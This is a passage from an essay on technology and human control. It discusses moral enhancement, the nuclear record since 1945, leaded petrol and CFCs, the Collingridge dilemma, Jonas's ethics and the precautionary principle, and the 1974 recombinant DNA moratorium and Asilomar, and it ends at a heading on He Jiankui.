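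Neither point decides much about nuclear weapons. Safety depends on whether causing harm is easier than preventing it. Persson and Savulescu observe that pilots, doctors and chefs have power over hundreds of lives every working day, and that laws and security measures keep them from abusing it. This observation weakens their case more than they seem to notice. If institutions can control that much dangerous power without changing anyone's character, the first four premises support changing people biologically only if the fifth is also true, and the fifth has the least evidence.

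Harris also argued that moral enhancement threatens the freedom to do wrong, without which doing right deserves no credit. He quoted Milton's God, who made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Persson and Savulescu replied that if people can be free even though causes fully determine what they do, an enhanced person is as free as someone who is naturally kind, and acts for the same reasons. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then a drug wouldn't fully determine them either, and the freedom survives. This reply works quite well for someone who chooses the treatment, but less well for compulsion, and in an earlier paper, which Harris quotes, Persson and Savulescu had written that safe and effective moral enhancement should be obligatory. Even if people remained free after compulsory treatment, the government would have taken away their choice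 about whether to have it.

Harris also doubted that any treatment could be precise enough, since a drug that dulls racist aversion may also dull the strong aversion people rightly feel toward a torturer. Racism rests partly on false beliefs, which people can correct by argument. He thought that education, law and public disapproval had reduced it dramatically within a century, without biological treatment.

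The philosophy student Alexander Andersson raised another objection in a 2014 essay, *Moral Enhancement Won't Work, for the Very Reason It Is Claimed to Be Desirable*. The essay starts from the claim that moral deficiencies keep people from making the right decisions. But people with those deficiencies would have to decide to enhance themselves, and decide well. This is nearly Russell's argument about the kidnapping physiologists, and here too moderately good people could be the solution. They would still have to agree on what counts as an improvement, and rival governments might each want the other side's soldiers to take the treatment first.

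As for the evolutionary premise, *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* (2021) argues that the important questions are ultimately whether a disposition is undesirable and whether people can change it, not where it came from. A tendency that evolved on the savannah may be easier to change than one learned at school.

Persson and Savulescu have since stressed that they never offered biomedical treatment as a cure-all. *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017) describes it as one part of an approach that also includes cultural and social measures. That is more reasonable, but they had conceded early on that such treatment was possible only to a very small extent. Nuclear weapons already exist, and controlling them has so far depended on people as they are.

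### The record since 1945

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, even though the United States had a monopoly until 1949. The United States later accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using the bomb, and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan without using it. Fear of retaliation may be enough to explain restraint towards a nuclear rival, but restraint towards a country that cannot retaliate in kind is harder to explain that way. Fear of the enemy's allies, doubts about military usefulness and worry about world opinion all played a part. Even so, restraint towards such countries is about the best evidence against the moral gap.

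Fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than people expected. In March 1963, when four states had tested one, President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. At the end of that decade there were seven, if one counts Israel, which has never admitted to having any, and India, which had tested a device. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Kennedy meant his statement as a warning, and it may have helped to prevent the spread he described by helping to bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

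The number of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and is now around 12,000, a fall of more than 80 per cent. A strict technological determinist would not have predicted this, since governments destroyed most of their stock of a technology that worked. The danger has not necessarily fallen by the same proportion, because a few hundred warheads could kill tens of millions of people in a day. Russia and the United States together keep roughly 2,000 ready to launch at short notice. China's arsenal is growing quickly and had reached at least 600 warheads by 2025.

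On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One went through most of the steps it would have taken over a target, including opening its parachute. Parker Jones, a weapons-safety engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. Others have answered that the switch was there to stop the bomb. Both descriptions are accurate, and the two sides disagree only about how many such safeguards a hydrogen bomb should have.

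On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar had not picked up anything, so he reported a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, and his superiors might well have reached the same conclusion, but he made the kind of small, correct decision that von Neumann described, despite the satellite warning.

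Neither incident had much to do with wickedness or with small-group morality. The bomber would have lost its wing even with a kinder crew. Harris had complained that Persson and Savulescu worried about malice and neglected "incompetence or stupidity". They agreed that moral enhancement would be necessary but not sufficient, though it is hard to see how it would have helped in these two cases.

Nuclear arms control treaties are in poor condition. The 1987 agreement that Reagan signed led to the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles, but it collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden one. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. A ban on all nuclear tests, which countries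 began signing in 1996, has never entered into force. Nearly every country still belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A newer treaty bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

All this is an odd fit for the institutional gap, though supporters of that idea might count it in their favour. Governments had written the rules and found ways to check compliance, then let the rules lapse, rather than failing to keep up with a new invention. An expired treaty also doesn't necessarily lead to an immediate arms race. When an earlier agreement on missiles ran out in 1977, both sides went on observing its limits for years.

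### Control or luck

The 81 years without a nuclear war are weak evidence, on their own, either that people can control the bomb or that they have been lucky. An optimist can take them as proof of control, while a pessimist can point to Goldsboro and Petrov as signs of luck.

If the chance of nuclear use in war is the same every year, p, then the chance of getting through 81 years without any is (1 − p)^81. The table gives this chance for several values of p, along with the chance of getting through another hundred years.

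| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of the next 100 years without use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% | 90% |
| 1% | 44% | 37% |
| 2% | 19% | 13% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

The record counts heavily against a risk of 5 per cent a year, since a world with that risk would have had less than one chance in sixty of lasting this long. But it does little to separate 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent, which would have given the world a 92 and a 44 per cent chance respectively. Someone who began by thinking those two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one, which is little reassurance. The record isn't evidence of luck either, because luck would mean that the annual risk was high, and a good outcome can't show that.

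The real risk has not been constant. It was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 than in most months of the 1990s. But letting p vary from year to year would mean estimating more unknown numbers from the same record of wars.

There are more near-accidents to study, but counting them shows only how often something goes wrong, not how likely each one was to start a war. If there had been twenty serious false alarms, each with a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, there would still be a 36 per cent chance (0.95 to the twentieth power) that none of them did. So a long list of alarms that came to nothing could mean that the last safeguard is excellent, or that it is mediocre and has held so far. To tell which, an investigator has to examine each case, as Jones did, and ask what else would have prevented a disaster.

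If a nuclear war had killed everybody, nobody would be here to observe it, so anyone able to check will always find that it hasn't happened. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. It doesn't affect smaller wars in the same way, because a war that destroyed ten cities would have left plenty of people to record it. The absence of any such war is therefore better evidence about the chance of losing ten cities than about the chance of losing everything, which is the one Anders wanted people to think about.

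## Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that thinned the ozone layer, did their damage over decades as people filled their tanks and used aerosol hairspray, whereas a nuclear war could do most of its damage in a day. Working for General Motors, the American engineer Thomas Midgley developed leaded petrol in the early 1920s and CFCs at the end of the decade. Experts warned about the lead before the petrol went on sale, but for more than forty years nobody suspected that CFCs harmed the ozone layer.

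### Lead in petrol

Midgley was trying to stop engine knock, the early ignition of fuel that kept carmakers from building more powerful engines. In 1921 he found that a very small amount of tetraethyl lead prevented it. General Motors began selling leaded petrol in 1923. The following year it formed the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil and the chemical company DuPont to make the additive. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the companies kept the word "lead" out of the firm's name and sales literature to avoid alarming the public.

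Doctors had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang near the ground in busy streets and be a "serious menace to the public health". The surgeon general asked General Motors whether it had considered this. Midgley replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He said the average street would probably be so free of lead that nobody could detect any.

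General Motors then paid the government's Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The Ethyl Corporation could comment on and approve drafts, and officials wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in their own letters. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to take part because General Motors was paying. Soon afterwards he lost his long-standing contracts with the Bureau and Standard Oil.

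In October 1924 five men who made the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey went mad and died within days of each other, and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six more workers had died at two other sites. Workers called the DuPont plant the "house of butterflies" because so many of them hallucinated insects. New York banned the sale of leaded petrol. The day after the fifth New Jersey death, the Bureau published its finding that exhaust was no danger to the public. Several leading doctors objected that the study had used too few animals for too short a time. Midgley washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show that it was safe, although he had spent part of the previous year recovering from lead poisoning.

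The surgeon general called a conference in Washington in May 1925. Industry speakers argued that the workers had been careless, and that leaded petrol was essential to American progress and no threat to people in the street. Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, pointed out that inspectors might control a factory but not a whole country. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

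The meeting lasted less than seven hours. The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. In 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's sale and use. It added that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease, that wider use might create conditions unlike those it had studied, and that research must continue. The Public Health Service never did that research. It recommended a maximum dose per gallon, which the company readily accepted, and the government made no regulations.

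For about forty years, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive. Their main expert, the toxicologist Robert Kehoe, found lead in factory workers who did not handle it and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. When critics said those workers had also breathed the fumes, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in the residents and in their food and utensils, and took this as confirmation. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Kehoe had confused what was typical with what was natural. Research in the 1960s and 1970s showed that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their ancestors had before the industrial revolution.

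In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. One reason was that lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to fit to clean up other exhaust gases. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the agency added health grounds partly because someone might invent a converter without platinum. Refiners and additive makers took their challenge as far as the Supreme Court and lost.

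The phase-out then produced the evidence that its supporters had lacked. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, and *Lead in petrol* (1990) found that the decline closely followed the falling use of lead in petrol. In 1979 a study led by Herbert Needleman found that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests. Needleman thus took part in the dispute he later wrote about with Gee, and their chapter argues one side of it, though the letters and conference records it quotes would damage the other side in anyone's account.

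The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, but many poorer countries kept using it. Smithsonian Magazine reports that 117 countries still used it less than twenty years before Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, ran out in July 2021. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all of them poisonous, and leaks killed people in their homes. In 1928 Midgley and two colleagues found a replacement, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC). In 1930 he demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society by filling his lungs with the gas and blowing out a candle, which showed that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. CFCs were also very stable. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioning, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids for electronics.

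In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock, using an extremely sensitive detector of his own invention, found traces of CFCs in the air over the Atlantic. He reported in 1973 that they presented "no conceivable hazard". In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland conceived of one. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up for years until they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O₃), which shields people from ultraviolet light:

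Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something else removes it. CFCs could reach the ozone layer because they were stable, which had also made them safe to use in a kitchen.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, four years after the hypothesis was proposed and before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. Efforts to restrict CFCs then slowed. The US National Research Council lowered its estimate of the eventual loss from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984, which gave governments a legitimate reason to wait.

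In May 1985 three British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station each October had fallen by about a third, from roughly 300 Dobson units to 200 (100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground level). A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Even Molina and Rowland's supporters had not predicted this loss, because their models left out the icy clouds that form over Antarctica in winter. Chemical reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine into a form that destroys ozone very quickly when the sun returns.

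Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, about two weeks before scientists announced the aircraft measurements that firmly linked the ozone hole to chlorine. At first, the treaty required richer countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments later banned production, with small exemptions, from 1996 in richer countries and 2010 in the rest. Every country has ratified the treaty. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, which administers it, reported that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out.

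If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* takes these dates from the most recent full assessment, published in 2022. The next is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

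The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while NOAA (2026) ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, and adds that the hole would have been even larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

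The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material, or "feedstock", for other products. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the treaty's negotiators expected production of these chemicals to decline and only 0.5 per cent to escape. Instead, use of the chemicals grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes. Emissions are therefore about nineteen times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 per cent escaped (2.63 × 7.2).

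Reimann (2026) calculates that continued leaks at this rate could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years (range six to eleven). The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* puts the new date at around 2073. That is much later than 2040 because it is the date for stratospheric chlorine and bromine, which will take longer than ozone to return to 1980 levels. The expected date on this measure had already slipped from 2049 to 2066 between the 2006 and 2022 assessments. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes that slip partly to better calculations and partly to unexpected emissions.

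### How long control took

| Event | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On sale in the United States | 1923 | 1930 |
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| First binding national limit in the United States | 1973 (51 years after the warning) | 1978 (4 years) |
| American ban | 1996 (74 years) | 1996 (22 years) |
| End worldwide | 2021 (99 years) | 2010 (36 years) |

Americans used leaded petrol for 73 years and CFCs for 66. For the first 44 of those 66 years, no one had given a reason to stop using CFCs. The foresight gap therefore explains most of the delay over CFCs but, judging by these dates, none of the delay over lead.

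The 51-year delay for lead depends on counting Clark's letter as a credible warning. A defender of the 1926 committee could say that Clark was guessing, that nobody had shown harm from small doses, and that there was no good evidence until Patterson's in 1965. On that view, control took eight years, and the case of lead is much more like that of CFCs. But the committee itself named the danger and the research that would settle the matter, and much of the ignorance that lasted until 1965 resulted from a decision not to do that research. If the Public Health Service had kept testing garage workers and city children through the 1930s, it would probably not have needed Patterson's evidence.

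The power explanation fits lead well because a remedy was available and the companies that stood to lose from it knew about it. The historian Bill Kovarik, in a panel in Needleman and Gee's chapter, describes how Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in October 1921 in a car running on petrol mixed with 30 per cent alcohol, and praised the fuel's freedom from knock. By April 1925 he and his superior, Charles Kettering, were telling the New York Times that scientists knew of no alternative to tetraethyl lead. The US Commerce Department had a report showing that two dozen other countries routinely used alternatives, mostly alcohol blends, but did not release it before the conference.

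Midgley thought that making alcohol from straw and corn stalks would cost two dollars a gallon, many times the price of petrol, and a few grams of lead did the same job as a much larger amount of alcohol. The companies could therefore make a commercial case for lead without deceiving anybody, but that does not excuse them for denying that the alternative existed.

CFC producers behaved similarly in some ways. DuPont, the largest, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986, when regulation seemed likely again and the company had a good chance of selling the replacements, it resumed the search and endorsed international limits. But the CFC producers had less time to cause delay and faced governments that had already banned most CFC spray cans.

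### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why control comes late is from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University. Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what harm the technology does, other things have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) describes the practical choice for governments as one between regulating too little, which may expose citizens to harm, and regulating too much, which may hold back innovation or drive it abroad.

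Collingridge advised people to assume that they would make mistakes and to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. In practice, his advice means starting small, watching for trouble, keeping alternatives in working order and avoiding projects that need a large investment before they are of any use. A reversible choice may be worth making even when it looks slightly worse on paper.

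CFCs fit the first half of the dilemma almost perfectly. In 1930 a chemist could have switched to another refrigerant at little cost, but had no reason to. The second half fits less well. By 1974 CFCs were in millions of products, yet spray-can makers changed to other propellants quite easily, and electronics firms found they could clean some circuit boards with soap and water, or skip the cleaning. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder, but overall the change cost much less than many manufacturers had predicted.

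Ending CFC production was easier than removing the CFCs already in the atmosphere. One common type lasts about a century there, so around three-quarters of what escaped in 1996 is still there in 2026 (e^(−30/100) ≈ 0.74). Collingridge's remedy would not have helped much. If one city had tested CFCs for ten years before anyone else used them, nobody would have learned anything, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and the quantity would have been too small to matter. Trial and error works only when errors show up soon and near the people who made them. Someone might have noticed in 1930 that a gas that nothing breaks down must go somewhere, and that it would be worth measuring where, but no instrument could have done so for decades.

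Lead does not fit the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because people foresaw the need for change when change was easiest. In 1925 the additive's only maker had stopped selling it, and cars could run without it. Collingridge discussed lead in petrol as an example of how a technology becomes entrenched, and that part of his account is sound. By the mid-1930s at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead. Carmakers designed engines for it, refiners planned their plants around it, and dealers who blended alcohol into their fuel could not get a licence to sell the additive.

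His remedy would have worked far better for lead than for CFCs. The surgeon general could have allowed leaded petrol in a few cities for ten years, measured the lead in residents' blood there and elsewhere, and kept alcohol blends on sale. The 1926 committee asked for something close to those measurements. But a government needs some independence from an industry to sustain such a trial, and in 1926 the Public Health Service lacked the money and, it seems, much desire to find it. Instead, the committee's cautious finding served as permission to sell leaded petrol, which is close to what Fressoz meant by disinhibition.

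The Montreal Protocol is a better example of Collingridge's approach than either product. Governments began with a partial cut, set up regular scientific assessments and allowed themselves to tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. They were wrong about feedstock, but measurements revealed the mistake, and they can still correct it.

### Jonas on remote effects

Hans Jonas, a fellow student and friend of Anders, thought that harms of this kind required a new ethics. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that earlier moral philosophy had dealt with actions with nearby, short-lived effects. Someone who lied or stole could see who suffered, and the victim could complain. Nobody had to ask whether there would still be people in a thousand years, because nothing anyone did could change that.

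Technology changed this, in his view, because small actions now add up. One motorist's exhaust harms nobody noticeably, and one can of hairspray does nothing to the ozone layer, but billions of such acts do damage. Much of the damage is to people not yet born, who must act in conditions that earlier generations have altered. Because these future people cannot protest, bargain or return a favour, an ethics based on rights that people claim from one another leaves them out.

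Kant judged a principle by whether everyone could consistently act on it. Jonas thought a generation could pass this test while using up the world for its own enjoyment, since there is no logical contradiction in wanting a splendid life now and no people later. His own imperative requires actions to have effects "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". By "genuine" he meant that people must not only survive but remain capable of responsibility, so a drugged and contented species would not satisfy him.

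He had trouble proving that humanity ought to continue. He argued that a newborn child, merely by breathing, puts an obligation on the adults around it. Most people would agree, but an obligation to feed a baby who exists does not imply an obligation to make sure that more babies are born. The imperative seems more secure as a premise, since most readers already accept it.

Jonas also believed in a foresight gap, in which people's power to cause distant effects always exceeds their knowledge of those effects. He thought anyone who waits for a certain forecast will therefore wait too long. He proposed that when the stakes are high enough, a forecast of harm should count for more than a forecast of benefit. Like Anders, he thought people should be afraid, but he wanted them to use fear as a method, because they often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it.

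He gave several reasons for favouring the bad forecast. A large undertaking can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right. Evolution works in tiny steps and can tolerate errors, while technology takes big steps and gathers momentum that makes it hard to turn back. And people may risk their own property, but not everything that others have, least of all the existence of humanity, merely to make a good life better. D'Alembert had objected to compulsory inoculation on similar grounds.

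The rule works only if someone has made a forecast. In 1930 nobody had forecast harm from CFCs, so the rule would not have helped. From 1974 it would have favoured an immediate ban, and the stakes were high enough for it to apply. In a 2009 simulation, NASA scientists estimated that if CFC use had kept growing, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Leaded petrol never threatened human existence, so strictly the rule does not cover it, but it did slow, cumulative damage to children's brains, which is the kind of harm that worried Jonas.

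### The precautionary principle and the cost of going without

Jonas's book was widely read in West Germany, where officials were already developing the idea that became the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A much stronger version would keep a new product off the market until its makers have shown it is safe. One doctor who had treated the poisoned workers took this position at the 1925 conference, saying the fuel should stay off sale until someone proved conclusively that it was not poisonous.

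The standard objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that going without a technology also harms people. For example, if an authority had kept CFCs off the market in 1930 to be safe, families would have been left with refrigerators that could poison them in their sleep. If bad forecasts deserve extra weight, so does the forecast of what happens without the technology, and following the rule would then mean both adopting the technology and rejecting it. Jonas made his position more vulnerable to this objection by suggesting that the mere possibility of catastrophe could be enough, since a determined pessimist can find such a possibility on either side of almost any choice. He also did not address how often alarms turn out to be false.

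Jonas's defenders can reply that he never meant the rule for ordinary risks. Refrigerator accidents differ in kind from the loss of the ozone layer, because a society can usually adopt a product ten years late, but it cannot recover from extinction. The reply is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out people who die during those ten years. Jonas would have had to say that the delay was worth their deaths. The reply also makes the rule much narrower, because very few technologies threaten everybody.

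When people compare costs, they risk counting only the ones they can measure. In 1925 General Motors could say how much fuel the lead additive would save, but nobody could say how many IQ points a child would lose. The European Environment Agency's *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction* uses the American phase-out to ask whether governments should demand proof before they count the cost of doing nothing. By 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency had blood tests from the first years of the phase-out, and it calculated that the benefits of removing most of the remaining lead would far exceed the costs. It could not have calculated this in 1973, because the data came from the cuts it had ordered since then.

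The Rio version of the precautionary principle applies when a threat is serious and the measure against it is worth its cost. Midgley's leaded petrol would have met that test in 1925. People who understood lead had given a specific warning, and there were other ways to stop an engine knocking, so a government could have kept the additive off the market at moderate cost. In 1930 a government would have had no grounds to stop his other invention, CFCs, and the refrigerants they replaced were killing people.

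## Genetic engineering and scientists' attempts to pause their own work

Scientists warned about genetic engineering before it had harmed anyone, whereas the warning about CFCs came decades after they went on sale. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments in their own field, and their colleagues agreed. If scientists could always do this, the claim that technology outruns human control would be very weak, so it matters why the pause worked and whether similar attempts have worked since.

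### The moratorium of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was one of the first to make it, using SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories use constantly and that lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had no plans to put his DNA into bacteria, but he held off further work because he could not be certain his staff were safe. By then, many of the people handling viruses were biochemists, who thought of them as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's safety habits.

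In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues made the question urgent when they put a gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and inserted it into *E. coli*. The bacteria copied the plasmid and became resistant. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy gave the task to Berg.

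The result was *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* in July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked for a safety committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Cohen and Boyer both signed, though they had as much to gain as anyone from continuing the work.

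Berg's committee, unlike the Bishop of Ripon in 1927, asked for a pause in only a few kinds of experiment and said what had to happen before those experiments could resume. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. Time's *Doomsday* found no precedent since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. Their attempt failed at first because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway.

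### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people, 16 of them journalists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Some thought that lifting the moratorium would be reckless, others thought there had never been any danger, and there was hardly any data to show who was right. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Brenner and colleagues, 1975) set out what most participants accepted, which was that scientists should design containment into every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

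| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that normally do not | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, weakened bacteria |
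| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more drugs | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air |

The participants deferred experiments they thought too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including those with DNA from the worst pathogens. They also proposed using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an accidental escape would do less harm. They insisted that researchers test such bacteria before relying on them.

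The NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976, with four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the lab. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so about ten might survive if it spilled. The guidelines therefore combined weakened bacteria with physical barriers. At EK3, researchers also had to confirm the bacteria's safety by feeding them to animals.

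The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, but most researchers had it. Congress considered several bills and passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for some months while a panel of residents studied it.

Researchers then began to test the risks instead of guessing at them. In one experiment, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978 and kept doing so. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them. Greenfieldboyce (2025) reported on American public radio that Asilomar's safeguards were still basically in place. Both accounts can be true because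 the system of containment levels survives but most experiments need little or no containment.

Berg and Singer counted millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. This is much better evidence of safety than 81 years without a nuclear war. If three experiments in a million caused a noticeable outbreak on average, the chance of a million passing without one would be about 5 per cent. But we can learn little from this record about the experiments that scientists were not allowed to do.

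The people who had seen no danger were therefore right, and James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter, but Berg did not. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* recounts that when Berg was asked about it on television in 1977, he replied that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do". He seems to be right. The moratorium lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment, and nobody could have known in 1974 that the bacteria were harmless. A precaution that delays little research and ends when the evidence comes in can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to exist.

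The case fits the institutional gap poorly, because the national guidelines came three years after the first bacterial experiment and long before there was a product to sell. It gives mixed support to the foresight gap. The scientists predicted a harm that did not occur, and Berg and Singer admit that very few people at Asilomar foresaw how far the technique would spread.

### What Asilomar left out

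The scientists at Asilomar reached agreement partly by discussing only safety. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015), in *CRISPR Democracy*, complained that the scientists had worried about laboratory accidents and so had nothing to offer when companies began deliberately releasing modified crops. The organisers had excluded ethics and weapons, and nobody came from the developing world. Senator Edward Kennedy objected at the time that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

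The second half of Kennedy's complaint is unfair, because 16 reporters attended the meeting, though they had no say in the outcome. Berg and Singer answered that the agenda was deliberately narrow because time was short and applications such as modified crops were still speculative. Berg added in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that the organisers expected others to deal with those questions as they became imminent.

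That defence is fair for engineered crops, which nobody planted outdoors until the 1980s, but poor for weapons. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and was then setting up a secret programme to make germs more dangerous through genetic engineering. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in *Spineless again* by the campaign group Biosafety Now, thinks the organisers had to exclude military uses because the meeting's purpose was to support voluntary controls that the NIH had already decided on. A debate in California would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme, but the programme's existence means that the perfect compliance of 1974 extended only to open science.

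Scientists were also judging their own field. This seems to have done little harm to safety, since their rules proved stricter than necessary. In January 1977 the Cambridge panel, none of whose members worked on recombinant DNA, accepted the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The conflict of interest probably had more effect on which questions people asked. Jasanoff and her colleagues describe something close to Fressoz's disinhibition, in which a rule about containment settles whether the work should go ahead at all. An important difference from the French decree of 1810 is that researchers kept testing the assumptions behind the NIH rules.

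Hurlbut has since argued in Science, in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that self-regulation wins public acquiescence for a while but creates distrust in the long run. The fight over genetically modified food is some evidence for this. Yet Berg pointed out that countries which keep such food out accept medicines made with the same techniques. If people distrusted scientists' self-regulation, they should also distrust insulin made this way. Diabetics gain a great deal from the insulin, while shoppers gain very little from a soybean that tolerates weedkiller, and this difference may explain public attitudes better than anything that happened at Asilomar.

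### He Jiankui and the edited embryos

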